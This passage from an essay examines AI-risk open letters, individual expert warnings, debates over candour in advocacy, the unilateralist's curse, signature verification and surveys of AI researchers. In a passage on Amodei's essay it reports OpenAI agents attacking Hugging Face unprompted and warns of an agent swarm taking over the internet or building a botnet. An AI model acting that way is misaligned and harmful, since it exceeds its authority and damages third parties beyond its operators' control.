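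The 267 anonymous signatories to *Pacing the Frontier* are listed by employer, as "Anonymous — Meta" or "Anonymous — OpenAI", so readers can count them towards each company's total. But readers can't tell whether an entry belongs to a chief scientist or a recruiter, or ask the signatory what she meant, and they have to trust the organisers that she exists. Anonymous signatories also risk little, so their signatures are weaker evidence of strong conviction than those of colleagues who signed by name and could suffer for it.

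A few people chose something in between and signed with a single name, such as "Jun" at Google or "Shu" at Anthropic. Teammates may recognise them, but a future employer who searches for their full names probably won't find the list.

Whether anonymous signatures can start a cascade depends on how much colleagues trust them. In the group where only one employee signed, suppose that one of the two people waiting for a second signature signs anonymously. If the others count that as a full signature, the other person who was waiting for two now signs by name, and the rest follow. If they count it as half a signature because they are not sure it is real, the total stops at one and a half and everyone else keeps waiting. The organisers' checks therefore matter to people deciding whether to sign as well as to journalists.

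Some Google and OpenAI employees later went further than the open letter. In March 2026 they supported Anthropic's legal case against the government with an amicus brief, a document in which outsiders offer a court their views. They signed in a personal capacity, according to Fortune, and gave their names because a judge needs to know who they are to decide how much weight to give their views.

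## Speaking alone

An expert who publishes a warning by herself chooses every word. She can state a probability that her colleagues think is too high, name the company she blames, and describe dangers that her allies would rather not mention. But if she is wrong, she can't point to others who signed the same statement. Geoffrey Hinton, Jacob Coxon and Dario Amodei have all signed joint statements on AI risk and also spoken for themselves, so we can compare their joint and individual statements.

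### Hinton leaves Google

On 1 May 2023, Hinton confirmed that he had left Google after a decade. He thought the New York Times had implied that he left to criticise the company, and he replied on Twitter that he had left so he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that Google had "acted very responsibly", according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). If he had called chatbots dangerous while at Google, he would have been commenting on his colleagues' products, and journalists would have asked whether the company agreed. His praise for Google also became more credible once it no longer paid him.

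He told the Times that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. He gave CNN another reason for not signing the pause letter in March, which was that people in China would keep working on AI if people in America stopped.

Four weeks after his announcement, Hinton signed the extinction statement. In interviews he described how AI might do harm, which the one-sentence statement does not. He worried about "bad actors", about armies using "robot soldiers", and about the speed of progress. The Millennial Source's *Why did Geoffrey Hinton, aka the “Godfather of AI,” leave Google?* (2023) quotes his advice to compare AI with what it had been five years earlier and "propagate it forwards". His remarks were more detailed than the joint statement but not more extreme, since most of these dangers fall short of extinction. He later gave a probability, which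 the statement also lacks, telling BBC Radio 4 in December 2024 that there was a 10–20% chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years.

He also said that part of him regretted his life's work and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". Few of the other signatories had done as much to make modern AI possible, so a joint text could hardly have included this admission.

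### Coxon and Amodei after *Pacing the Frontier*

Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He signed *Pacing the Frontier* as an Anthropic employee in July 2026, resigned on 8 September, and posted his own warning on X the same day. A few days later Amodei, who ran Anthropic, published an essay. Coxon's post and Amodei's essay both went well beyond *Pacing the Frontier*, which both men had signed.

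| | *Pacing the Frontier* | Coxon's post | Amodei's essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | AI develops beyond human understanding or control | AI kills everyone | A swarm of AI agents takes over the internet, with worse to follow |
| Date | None | By the end of the decade | In 6–12 months, for the swarm |
| Source of the problem | Competitive pressure on every company and country | OpenAI and Anthropic, which are "racing" | AI that speeds up its own development, and commercial pressure |
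| Need for a slowdown | Society "may need the option" | The companies are "gambling with our lives" | "We must slow the pace" |

Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, according to Fortune (2026). Coxon could write this without the agreement of Amodei or his employees. If the organisers of the July statement had included it, they would have lost Amodei's signature and probably those of many of his employees.

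He also tried to answer people who thought such warnings were advertising. He had left two months before any of his equity vested, and told a reporter, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He might still have wanted attention or a new career, but he had given up money that depended on the company's success. That makes it easier to believe he was sincere, though his forecast could still be wrong.

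Coxon spoke alone, but his best-known sentence was about other people. He wrote that "the people building AI" earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he added that many executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding phrases for the press but expressed fear privately. He was claiming to represent other people's views, and readers could not check the private conversations behind that claim. It was also too broad, since at least one Anthropic signatory, Jeremy Hadfield, did not yet think in July that the pace was dangerous.

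Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (work on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, partly confirmed the claim. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", then switched to "I" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* pointed out that this was his personal estimate, not the company's. He did not repeat Coxon's accusation. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* quotes him as believing that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He wrote this while still employed there, so at Anthropic, at least, a senior researcher could say something alarming without resigning.

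Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons why he had become more worried. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors. And in July, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being told to. He feared that within a year a similar but more capable swarm of agents could build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

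He then defined "pacing", which the joint statement had left undefined. He wrote that it means companies take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it, not that they halt training or technical progress. He also wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have used the time well. He compared studying the alignment of that period's models to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria", and said researchers could learn much from current models. Some of the employees who signed in July want a full stop, and others may have supported the 2023 pause, so they would have refused to sign a text containing either passage.

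As chief executive, Amodei could also make commitments for Anthropic, and he promised to give outside evaluators access like that of employees so they could check whether the company followed its own safety practices. He proposed that companies in democracies then agree on standards and limits, and that governments seek agreement with China and other authoritarian states. Sam Altman soon said that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right" and made no promise. An engineer who had published the same essay could not have secured Anthropic's commitment, let alone OpenAI's.

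Amodei's position also limits what he can write. In his November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", and that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz argued in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has to maintain that careful companies can reduce the risk to an acceptable level, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of staying at the front. Amodei may well believe what he wrote, but he would have had strong reasons to write it even if he didn't. Anthropic had also begun preparing to sell shares to the public, and Alberto noted in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some people read the September essay as marketing for the sale and others as far too weak. Hinton and Coxon had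 removed this kind of doubt about their motives by leaving their companies, but Amodei could do so only by giving up the job that allowed him to make promises.

### The argument for saying what one believes

Coxon's complaint about executives who sound calmer in public than in private resembled an earlier one in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, published in October 2023 by Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who had founded the AI safety company Conjecture. They had met many people who privately thought that progress towards human-level AI should stop, but considered this infeasible and advocated something milder. These people avoided false statements but were "tactical" about which true ones they made, so that officials would take them seriously. Leahy and Alfour argued that hiding a belief is lying if it predictably leads others to believe something false.

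Leahy and Alfour were particularly concerned with responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more dangerous. Many safety researchers loudly supported these policies but said only quietly, or not at all, that they wanted companies to stop. As a result, people repeatedly told Leahy and Alfour that they were in a minority and that most experts thought companies could safely continue.

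If 60 of 100 experts want a stop but 50 of those 60 publicly support the companies' policies instead, an official will count only ten experts who want a stop, and so will the 50. Leahy and Alfour told such people that they were themselves the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public treats as respectable.

The two admitted that someone who speaks honestly will lose influence in the short term. They expected the loss to be temporary if leaders and funders spoke honestly together. But they thought people should be honest even if honesty seemed to increase the danger, because deception has consequences the deceiver does not foresee. Their evidence about what others believed came from private conversations, which readers had to take on trust.

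Nate Soares argued more from results. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he described a dinner with an elected official at which he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim they made was that future AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied with much larger worries, including superintelligence wiping people out, and thought the process could start in as little as three years. The guests had softened their message, though the official was already more worried than they sounded.

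Soares also described the response to the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Of the about seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares had expected much less praise. But he said most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would endorse it publicly. Endorsers such as Suzanne Spaulding and Jack Shanahan had already left government. The replies are good evidence that people who don't risk losing an office will listen to a blunt warning, but weaker evidence about people who do.

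Soares used "courage" to mean naming the danger one actually worries about, politely if necessary. In the comments on *A case for courage*, he approved of saying "I'm not talking about a tiny risk", and disapproved of someone who fears superintelligence saying only that everyone can agree terrorists should not get bioweapons. One reader noticed that the good examples all began with what "I" think, while the bad ones told listeners what they ought to accept. Another observed that someone who thinks the risk is lower than Soares does can follow the same advice by stating the lower figure plainly.

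Soares would even accept a statement like "nobody should be racing, but I'm building it because I'd do it better than the next person", as long as the speaker means it. Amodei has not said this. Whether he meets Soares's standard depends on whether he really thinks a pause is undesirable or privately wants one, and readers can't tell which from the essays.

### Whether a narrower message is a lie

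The main reply to Leahy and Alfour came from a reader who thought they had used the word "lie" to win the argument in advance. The reader thought that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15, because it has a better chance of passing, is dishonest only if she elsewhere misrepresents her preference for $20.

Alfour answered some of his critics in *on lies and liars*. He defined a lie as any communication that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker thinks. He accepted that lies can be justified, for instance to a murderer looking for one's friend, or to strangers prying into one's private life. He also accepted that people can lie by accident, as they can insult someone by accident. Under this definition, a sincere speaker whose audience misunderstands her may have lied, which is not what most people mean by the word. He thought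 someone who has to lie to keep a job should probably leave it.

The campaigner doesn't deceive a reporter if she tells him that $15 is what she thinks the legislature will pass, but she does if she says $15 would be enough for any family to live on and doesn't believe it. Similarly, a researcher who wants a ban on superintelligence can honestly support outside evaluators by calling them a useful first step. She misleads people if she calls a ban naive, or lets an official believe that evaluators would make her feel safe. So the minimum-wage example justifies advocating a second-best policy, but not hiding one's preferred policy from someone who asks.

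Another objection, from a commenter on Soares's essay, concerned the effect of "stop" on the listener. He put the risk at about 25% and thought a badly designed halt could make many possible futures worse. He compared the slogan to that of Iranian leftists who called for an end to the Shah's rule without thinking enough about what would replace it. Someone replied that people with such doubts often tell outsiders they favour continuing with safeguards, but don't mention that they would stop if they knew how to do it well. The commenter admitted he had sometimes done this, and said he was trying to say more consistently that he wished nobody were building these systems.

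Some readers also thought that Leahy and Alfour's campaign would make company heads less candid, because the two had used Amodei's frank remarks about extinction to attack his company's policy. Others answered that company heads should tell the truth about a danger this serious, however critics used what they said. Both views can be right, because an executive may have a duty to speak but will still say less if critics punish him every time he does.

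### Candour in private meetings

People who work with officials have a practical reason to say less. *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (2023) is a written dialogue between Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, and OliviaJ, who moved to Washington after working at Conjecture. OliviaJ had once shared Leahy and Alfour's opinion but had become more sympathetic to policy staff. She had heard second-hand of a congressional office that took someone less seriously after they mentioned extinction. Extinction risk also takes a long time to explain, meetings are short, and several further steps separate it from the policy under discussion. She was often tempted to mention it briefly and then discuss cyberattacks or bioweapons, which officials already understood and she also considered real dangers.

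She conceded that this misleads people about what worries her most, and that it keeps her from sounding like someone who thinks everyone might die. She doubted that an official who puts "catastrophic risk" in a press release after such a meeting has really taken in a 10% chance of extinction.

Habryka objected to policy staff who asked friends to conceal their connections, because he feared the public would stop trusting the whole group once it found out. He did not think people had to explain their deepest fears in every meeting. But he suspected that years of advice to keep quiet had delayed progress. In his account, progress on policy began only after people ignored that advice in 2023 and published the two open letters and Yudkowsky's article in TIME. He allowed that ChatGPT might have been the reason people listened, and OliviaJ doubted that anyone could have spoken so loudly before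 its release without the ridicule they feared.

The dispute over SB 1047 shows how hard it is to settle this with evidence. Soares had advised the bill's drafters to name extinction openly and write the bill to prevent it. They wrote a milder bill, which the California legislature weakened and passed, but the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters concluded that slightly milder wording might have saved it. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken it for ordinary regulation of a young industry because it didn't mention what its supporters feared. A commenter asked which opponents would have supported a stronger bill. Soares recalled telling the drafters that his version would be less likely to pass but would improve the public debate, though he warned that hindsight might have affected his memory. So he and the drafters may have disagreed less about the bill's chances than about whether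 passing it was the main aim.

Soares's best story, about the dinner, is an example of private work. An expert who tells an official everything in private and publishes nothing avoids most of what Leahy and Alfour object to, as long as she doesn't say something different in public. But nobody else learns what she or the official thinks. Similarly, Alfour distrusts private arguments because opponents can concede a point, prepare an answer to it, and never have to admit publicly that they had overlooked it.

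### Who gets heard and how warnings compare

Newspapers around the world reported Hinton's resignation partly because he had won the Turing Award. A researcher with the same worries and better evidence but no prize might have got a few hundred readers. A joint statement lets her get some of the attention he attracts, since her name appears on the same list.

Coxon seems to be a counterexample. Few people outside the field had heard of him, yet his post got more than 150 million views within two days. Fortune (2026) compared it with earlier exits and mass statements, including *Pacing the Frontier*, and found that none had produced quite the same effect. But he had a well-known employer, a resignation to announce and a senior colleague who publicly agreed with him. Hardly anyone remembers the posts that failed to spread, so we can infer little from his success about what the next unknown researcher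 should expect.

Individual warnings are also difficult to combine, because people choose their own outcomes and dates.

| Speaker | Stated chance | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, December 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction | 30 years |
| Amodei, September 2025, at an Axios event | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
| Coxon, September 2026 | "Could" | Everyone dies | By the end of the decade |
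| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years |

If the risk is the same every year, Hinton's 10–20% over thirty years comes to only about 3–7% over ten, which makes Hubinger the more worried of the two, even though Hinton's figure looks at least as alarming. The order could be reversed if Hinton expects most of the danger in the first decade. Amodei's 25% can't be ranked against either figure because his outcome might include disasters that most people survive. A journalist who reports that experts put the risk at "10 to 25%" has combined answers to different questions. Experts could avoid this without giving up their independence by each answering the same agreed question as well as making their own statement.

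### The unilateralist's curse

The freedom to speak without anyone's permission is most dangerous when one person can release something that everyone else would keep secret. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In their example, several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everybody, and each makes an imperfect estimate of whether it would do more good than harm. If any one of them can act alone, the decision falls to whoever has the most favourable estimate, and that person is more likely than the others to be too optimistic.

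Suppose 20 researchers know how to make an AI system help with a biological weapon. Publishing the method would be a mistake, but each researcher has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it wise, perhaps because they think it would help people build defences. The chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 64%. To bring that down to 5%, each researcher's chance of error would have to fall to about 0.26%.

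It is far easier to require a second opinion.

| Number of the 20 who must approve | Chance of a mistaken release |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 8% |

These figures apply only if people's errors are independent. If all 20 rely on the same faulty argument, they will make the same mistake, and asking two colleagues will not help much. If their errors always coincide, the risk is 5% however many people must approve.

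Physicists faced a similar choice in 1939. Leo Szilard saw that a bomb might be possible if splitting a uranium atom released enough neutrons, and he asked colleagues in several countries not to publish their measurements. Some Americans were willing to wait, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who later added footnotes to Russell's manifesto, published his results in Paris that spring. The others then had little reason to withhold theirs. Within days of his paper on the number of neutrons, German scientists had written to their government about nuclear explosives. They might have written anyway, but Joliot-Curie could undermine Szilard's plan alone because it depended on everyone's cooperation.

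Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position give some weight to what the group would decide, which they can do by discussing the matter, voting, or asking themselves why nobody else has acted. If 19 equally informed colleagues have judged a disclosure unwise, the twentieth should doubt her own judgment. But if they kept quiet because of confidentiality terms or fear of dismissal, their silence is weak evidence about whether the public should know.

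The curse applies much less to opinions than to information such as a method for making a weapon. Once such a method is public, nobody can withdraw it, and the first person to publish does almost all the harm. An opinion usually changes the debate only a little, and better ones can outweigh it if it is mistaken. When Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone, people who disagreed could answer him the same day, and readers could decide how much weight to give his view.

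Some opinions are harder to take back than others. OliviaJ disliked requests to keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, but she was inclined to accept them when the worry was that a government would hear how powerful AI could become and decide to build it faster. An expert who convinces a president that superintelligence is near may not be able to persuade him later not to build it. The expert should consult people who disagree with her before she meets him, even if she isn't revealing any secrets.

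For most warnings, the same arithmetic is a reason to let people speak alone. If 20 engineers have each noticed a real danger and each has an independent 5% chance of saying so publicly, the public has a 64% chance of hearing about it. That chance falls to almost zero if the engineers may speak only when a majority agrees to.

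## Judging what a list of signatures shows and what it changes

Suppose a senator's aide receives a statement on AI risk with 1,000 signatures and has an afternoon to decide how much weight to give it. She can first check whether the names are real. Then she can ask how many people could have signed and how the organisers reached them, and look for surveys that asked similar questions of people regardless of whether they agreed with the statement. Whether the statement will change anything is a separate question, and there is less evidence on it.

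### Checking the names

When the pause letter appeared in March 2023, its web form added names to the public list before anyone had checked them. False entries soon appeared for Xi Jinping and for Yann LeCun, who disagreed with the letter and had to deny publicly that he had signed it. The organisers deleted false entries as they noticed them, then stopped displaying new names until their checks caught up. A few hundred made-up names of unknown people would hardly have affected a list of more than 30,000, but one false entry for a Turing Award winner such as LeCun could mislead a reader who looked only at the top of the list.

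The Future of Life Institute now checks every signature by e-mail, filters out spam and duplicates, and has someone on its data team review the rest. It marks a signature as "verified" only if the institute has been in direct contact with the signer or has found a public declaration by them. The "verified" mark matters to the aide because an e-mail check shows only that someone controls an address, not that the signer is a professor of computer science.

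Before launching the extinction statement, the Center for AI Safety built a system that required people to confirm their signatures from a work e-mail address. Some people overlooked the confirmation message, so the Center made it more conspicuous. It also published only the names of sufficiently prominent signatories, because the organisers thought this would give the list more authority. One researcher complained that no new names had appeared since before the announcement. He thought academics would have found it more useful to know who at their own university had signed, since few of them would ever work with Geoffrey Hinton. A list compiled this way is fairly safe from impostors, but its length depends on how prominent the organisers require signatories to be and how quickly they add names.

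The Statement on Superintelligence has far too many signatories for a small staff to check, so its site asks signatories to judge one another from linked accounts and other details. The software draws on a method that Srijan Kumar and colleagues published in *Edge Weight Prediction in Weighted Signed Networks* (2016), which gives less weight to raters who often disagree with everyone else. If three people rate a suspicious entry −1 and a friend of the faker rates it +1, the average is −0.5, which is 1.5 away from the friend's rating and 0.5 away from the others. If a rater's weight falls steadily to zero at a gap of 2, the largest possible, the friend keeps a weight of 0.25 and the others keep 0.75, so her rating of the next fake will count a third as much as each of theirs. But if the faker brings ten friends, the method will treat the three honest raters as less reliable than the friends.

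The aide can also check 30 randomly chosen names herself, by looking for a public comment by each person or writing to them. If a tenth of the entries were false, the chance that all 30 were real would be 0.9^30, or about 4%. So if all 30 are real, she can be fairly confident that less than a tenth of the list is false.

### How many could have signed

Even when the names are real, she still can't tell from them how common the opinion is. If everyone who signed agrees with the text, the number of signatures is the number of experts who agree multiplied by the share of them who sign. A common opinion can therefore get the same number of signatures as a rare one, if a smaller share of the experts who hold it sign.

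| Experts who agree | Share of them who sign | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | All | 1,000 |
| 2,000 (20%) | One in two | 1,000 |
| 6,000 (60%) | One in six | 1,000 |
| 9,000 (90%) | One in nine | 1,000 |

The aide can conclude that at least 10% of the experts agree. She can't rule out that all of them do, because some people who agree never hear of a statement, some are too busy to sign, and some fear their employer's reaction. In the third row, for example, half of the 6,000 might have heard of the statement and a third of those might have signed.

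A second list with the opposite message doesn't help much. If 500 of the same 10,000 experts signed a rival letter, the aide would know that at least 10% hold one view and at least 5% the other, but she would know nothing about the remaining 85%. The British Computer Society's letter, which denied that AI was an existential threat, had 1,300 signatures, while the extinction statement had several hundred. These counts don't show that the Society's view was more common, because the Society accepted any supporter it could find, while the Center accepted only people who met its bar.

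Organisers could make their lists much more informative by publishing the number of people they invited. A thousand signatures from 1,500 invitations would show that two thirds of those invited agreed enough to sign, though that share would still depend on whom the organisers chose to invite.

### Signature ratios for *Pacing the Frontier*

A company's employees are easier to count than "experts". The table gives the numbers behind Andrew Trask's ratios for *Pacing the Frontier*, as thezvi reports them. The last column shows how far each ratio would change if the true headcount were up to 25% higher or lower.

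| Employer | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 7.8–13.1% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 2.7–4.5% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 1.6–2.6% |

LinkedIn's numbers could easily be off by this much. Some employees have no profile, some former employees haven't updated theirs, and contractors may name the company as their employer. Trask counted signatures by searching the site's text, which can count an entry such as "Google DeepMind, Google" twice.

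The ratio for Google has a worse problem, because its two numbers seem to count different groups. The 199 people listed under Google on the launch-day copy of *Pacing the Frontier* include a security officer at Google Cloud, and most of the others do not name a division, whereas 10,219 looks like the size of DeepMind alone. If only half of the 199 work at DeepMind, its ratio is about 1%. For Google as a whole, whose parent company has more than 180,000 employees, the ratio is about 0.1%.

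These ratios also don't give the share of researchers who signed, because some signatories have other jobs. Anthropic's include a recruiter and an account executive, and Meta's include a content producer. Mowshowitz thought the effort to gather signatures had concentrated on senior people and that far more than 4% of the best-known names had signed. At least five of Anthropic's co-founders signed, a far higher rate than among its staff as a whole. An official who wants to know what leading researchers think would learn more from a list of the 200 most senior researchers at each company that showed which of them had signed.

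If the signatures were sincere, roughly one Anthropic employee in ten wanted the tools for a slowdown enough to sign. Signing was probably easier and more expected at Anthropic than at OpenAI, because Anthropic's chief executive had signed and the company had endorsed the text. The gap between the two companies therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's employees are three times as likely to want a way to slow down.

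### Signatures gathered through friends and colleagues

About 86% of the 1,324 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* that Willison reported on 2 August had arrived by the first evening. More than a thousand people are unlikely to have found the site by chance in a few hours. Most of them probably heard about the statement from colleagues, many before it was public.

Most organisers work this way, and there is nothing improper about it, but it affects what the total means. People tend to ask friends they expect to agree, and those friends ask their own friends, so the list can grow very long without leaving one circle of like-minded people. An employee in another circle, who might have refused, is never asked.

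Even a list that reached everyone would contain overlapping evidence, because colleagues learn from the same sources. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that a second expert adds no evidence if she would agree with the first whether or not the first was right. So if Bea signs whenever her manager does, the aide can ignore her name. Her signature adds evidence if she would refuse to sign some of the statements he signs by mistake, and it adds more the better she is at spotting his mistakes.

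Statisticians measure this overlap by the correlation, ρ, between two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. When ρ is the same for every pair, n people provide only as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent people.

| Correlation between errors | Value of 100 signatures | Value of 1,000 signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 91 |
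| 0.05 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 5 |

With a correlation of just 0.05, the last 900 signatures add only as much information as about three independent opinions. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI researchers, but it can't be close to zero inside a company where everyone has seen the same unpublished results and listens to the same leaders. News also raises it across companies, as the break-in at Hugging Face probably did.

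The aide should therefore give more weight to the variety of the signatories than to their number. Staff at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic see different internal results and have reason to doubt each other's claims, so she learns more from 50 signatures from each company than from 150 from one. The philosophers and pandemic specialists on the extinction statement brought other kinds of expertise, but most of them probably relied on AI researchers for the technical facts. She still has no reason to dismiss either list, because even five independent, well-informed people who all reported a danger would deserve a hearing.

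### Surveys of researchers

A survey's great advantage over a petition is that people who disagree can take part. Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. The surveys had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. Researchers answered the next survey in late 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish the results, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, until 2026. By then the answers were more than a year and a half old and predated the break-in at Hugging Face. Employees, by contrast, can sign a statement within days of such an event.

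The response rate to the AI Impacts survey was about 21% in 2016, 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. In 2023, AI Impacts asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace than the current one, 27% the current pace and 38% a faster one. The true share who wanted a slower pace among all the researchers surveyed could be anywhere from 5%, if no nonrespondents wanted one, to 90%, if they all did. Without assumptions about nonrespondents, the survey narrows the range of possible support only slightly more than a petition signed by a tenth of the field.

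The survey is still much better evidence, because the worst case is unlikely. Researchers who disagree with a petition can't sign it, but those who want faster progress have as much reason to answer a survey as those who want slower progress. AI Impacts also found that, among the people it invited, most groups had answered at similar rates. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts pays respondents and has varied the amount to see how to get more responses. Payment should attract people with no strong feelings about AI, who rarely sign petitions.

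More recent studies have reached narrower groups. The November 2026 survey covered by Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, found that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Some of the large difference from the 35% in 2023 may reflect a real change of opinion, since a great deal happened in those three years. But the 2023 question was about AI progress in general, which includes medical imaging and translation, and someone can want faster progress there and slower progress at the frontier. The aide would need to know who was invited, how many replied and what other answers they could have chosen before calling the difference a trend.

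*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions, see a summary of the group's answers and answer again. Of the 272 participants, 99% had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Among those whose employer is known, 45% worked at universities and 4%, or nine people, at frontier AI companies. The group is well qualified to judge which risks are worst. But people who think AI is safe rarely make a career of studying its dangers, so the group's answers are poor evidence of whether AI is risky at all.

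*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. This supports the concern behind *Pacing the Frontier*, which appeared almost a year after the interviews. But the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the company researchers, and academics could sign *Pacing the Frontier* only if they also worked in the industry. A similar statement circulated at universities might have attracted fewer signatures. The interviewers could learn from 25 people why the two groups disagreed, but not how large the difference is across the whole field.

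Surveys can also put one question to several groups. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting events, when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. A petition signed by experts could not have shown that skilled forecasters with no special knowledge of AI expected faster progress than the experts did.

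### How the wording of a question changes the answer

In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. It asked others for the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. This is only one way the outcome could happen, so it can't be more likely than the outcome itself. Naming a cause probably made the danger easier to imagine.

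Answers to a second pair of questions in the same survey differed far more. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could fully automate every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. A journalist could truthfully report either as the researchers' forecast.

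AI Impacts has known about this since its earlier surveys. It asks test respondents to think aloud as they answer, keeps several versions of important questions, and reports the differences. A petition has only one wording, so its readers can't tell whether a slightly different sentence would have had twice as many signatories or half as many.

People who report a survey can also change the meaning of an answer. For a forecast about 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what share of the panel would say that AI progress most resembled a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, and the Institute reported this as the probability of rapid progress. But an expert could give that answer either because they were certain that 23 panellists in 100 would choose "rapid", and so that most would reject it, or because they saw a 23% chance that all of them would choose it.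 The Institute corrected its report after a reader of *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, objected in November 2025.

Who answers can matter even more than the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people at an event at Harvard that used a question adapted from AI Impacts' first one. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' 5%. The questions differed slightly and the surveys were more than two years apart, but the main reason for the difference is probably that people who choose to attend an event on extinction risk are unusually worried about it. A petition passed around that room would have collected many signatures but shown almost nothing about the views of people who weren't there.

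### Replacing petitions with surveys of named experts

After Bruce Schneier explained that he had signed the extinction statement without expecting extinction, a forum commenter said the organisers should have published a survey instead. It would have listed the probability each well-known figure gave for each risk, and shown who had accepted money from certain funders.

Economists already have something similar. For more than a decade, a centre at the University of Chicago has sent short policy statements to a fixed panel of prominent economists. Each chooses an answer from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", rates their confidence from 1 to 10 and may add a comment. The centre publishes every answer under the economist's name and shows who did not reply. A similar AI panel would have let Schneier record both a low probability of extinction and a high priority for AI policy. It would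 also have shown what LeCun thought, not just that his name was missing.

Publishing names can make people less candid, though. A company researcher who won't sign a petition because she fears her employer's reaction is unlikely to publish a 30% estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and may give 5% instead. Organisers could measure this effect by randomly splitting a large panel in two and asking both halves the same question, one half named and the other anonymous. If 40% of the named half and 60% of the anonymous half wanted a slowdown, the 20-point difference would be a rough estimate of how much the prospect of publication had changed people's answers.

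Whoever chooses the panel also strongly influences the result. A panel with ten people from AI ethics and ten from AI safety would give different answers from one with 20 company scientists, and people in each field would accuse the organisers of bias. Choosing members for the Chicago panel is easier because economists largely agree on which universities are leading.

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were making a joint request to the US government, which they could not have done through a survey. Organisers could get most of the benefit of both a petition and a survey by adding two or three questions to the form that people sign, such as how likely they think a disaster is and whether they would slow down today. Readers would understand the list far better if they learned, for example, that a third of signatories put the risk below 1%. The answers would still leave out everyone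 who refused to sign, so a survey of the whole field is the better way to find out what experts think, while a petition is more useful for learning what some of them are prepared to request.

### What experiments on expert messages have found

The best evidence that expert agreement can change public opinion comes from research on climate change. Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, recruited 10,527 people online. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, a second also read that 88% agree it is a crisis, and a third read neither.

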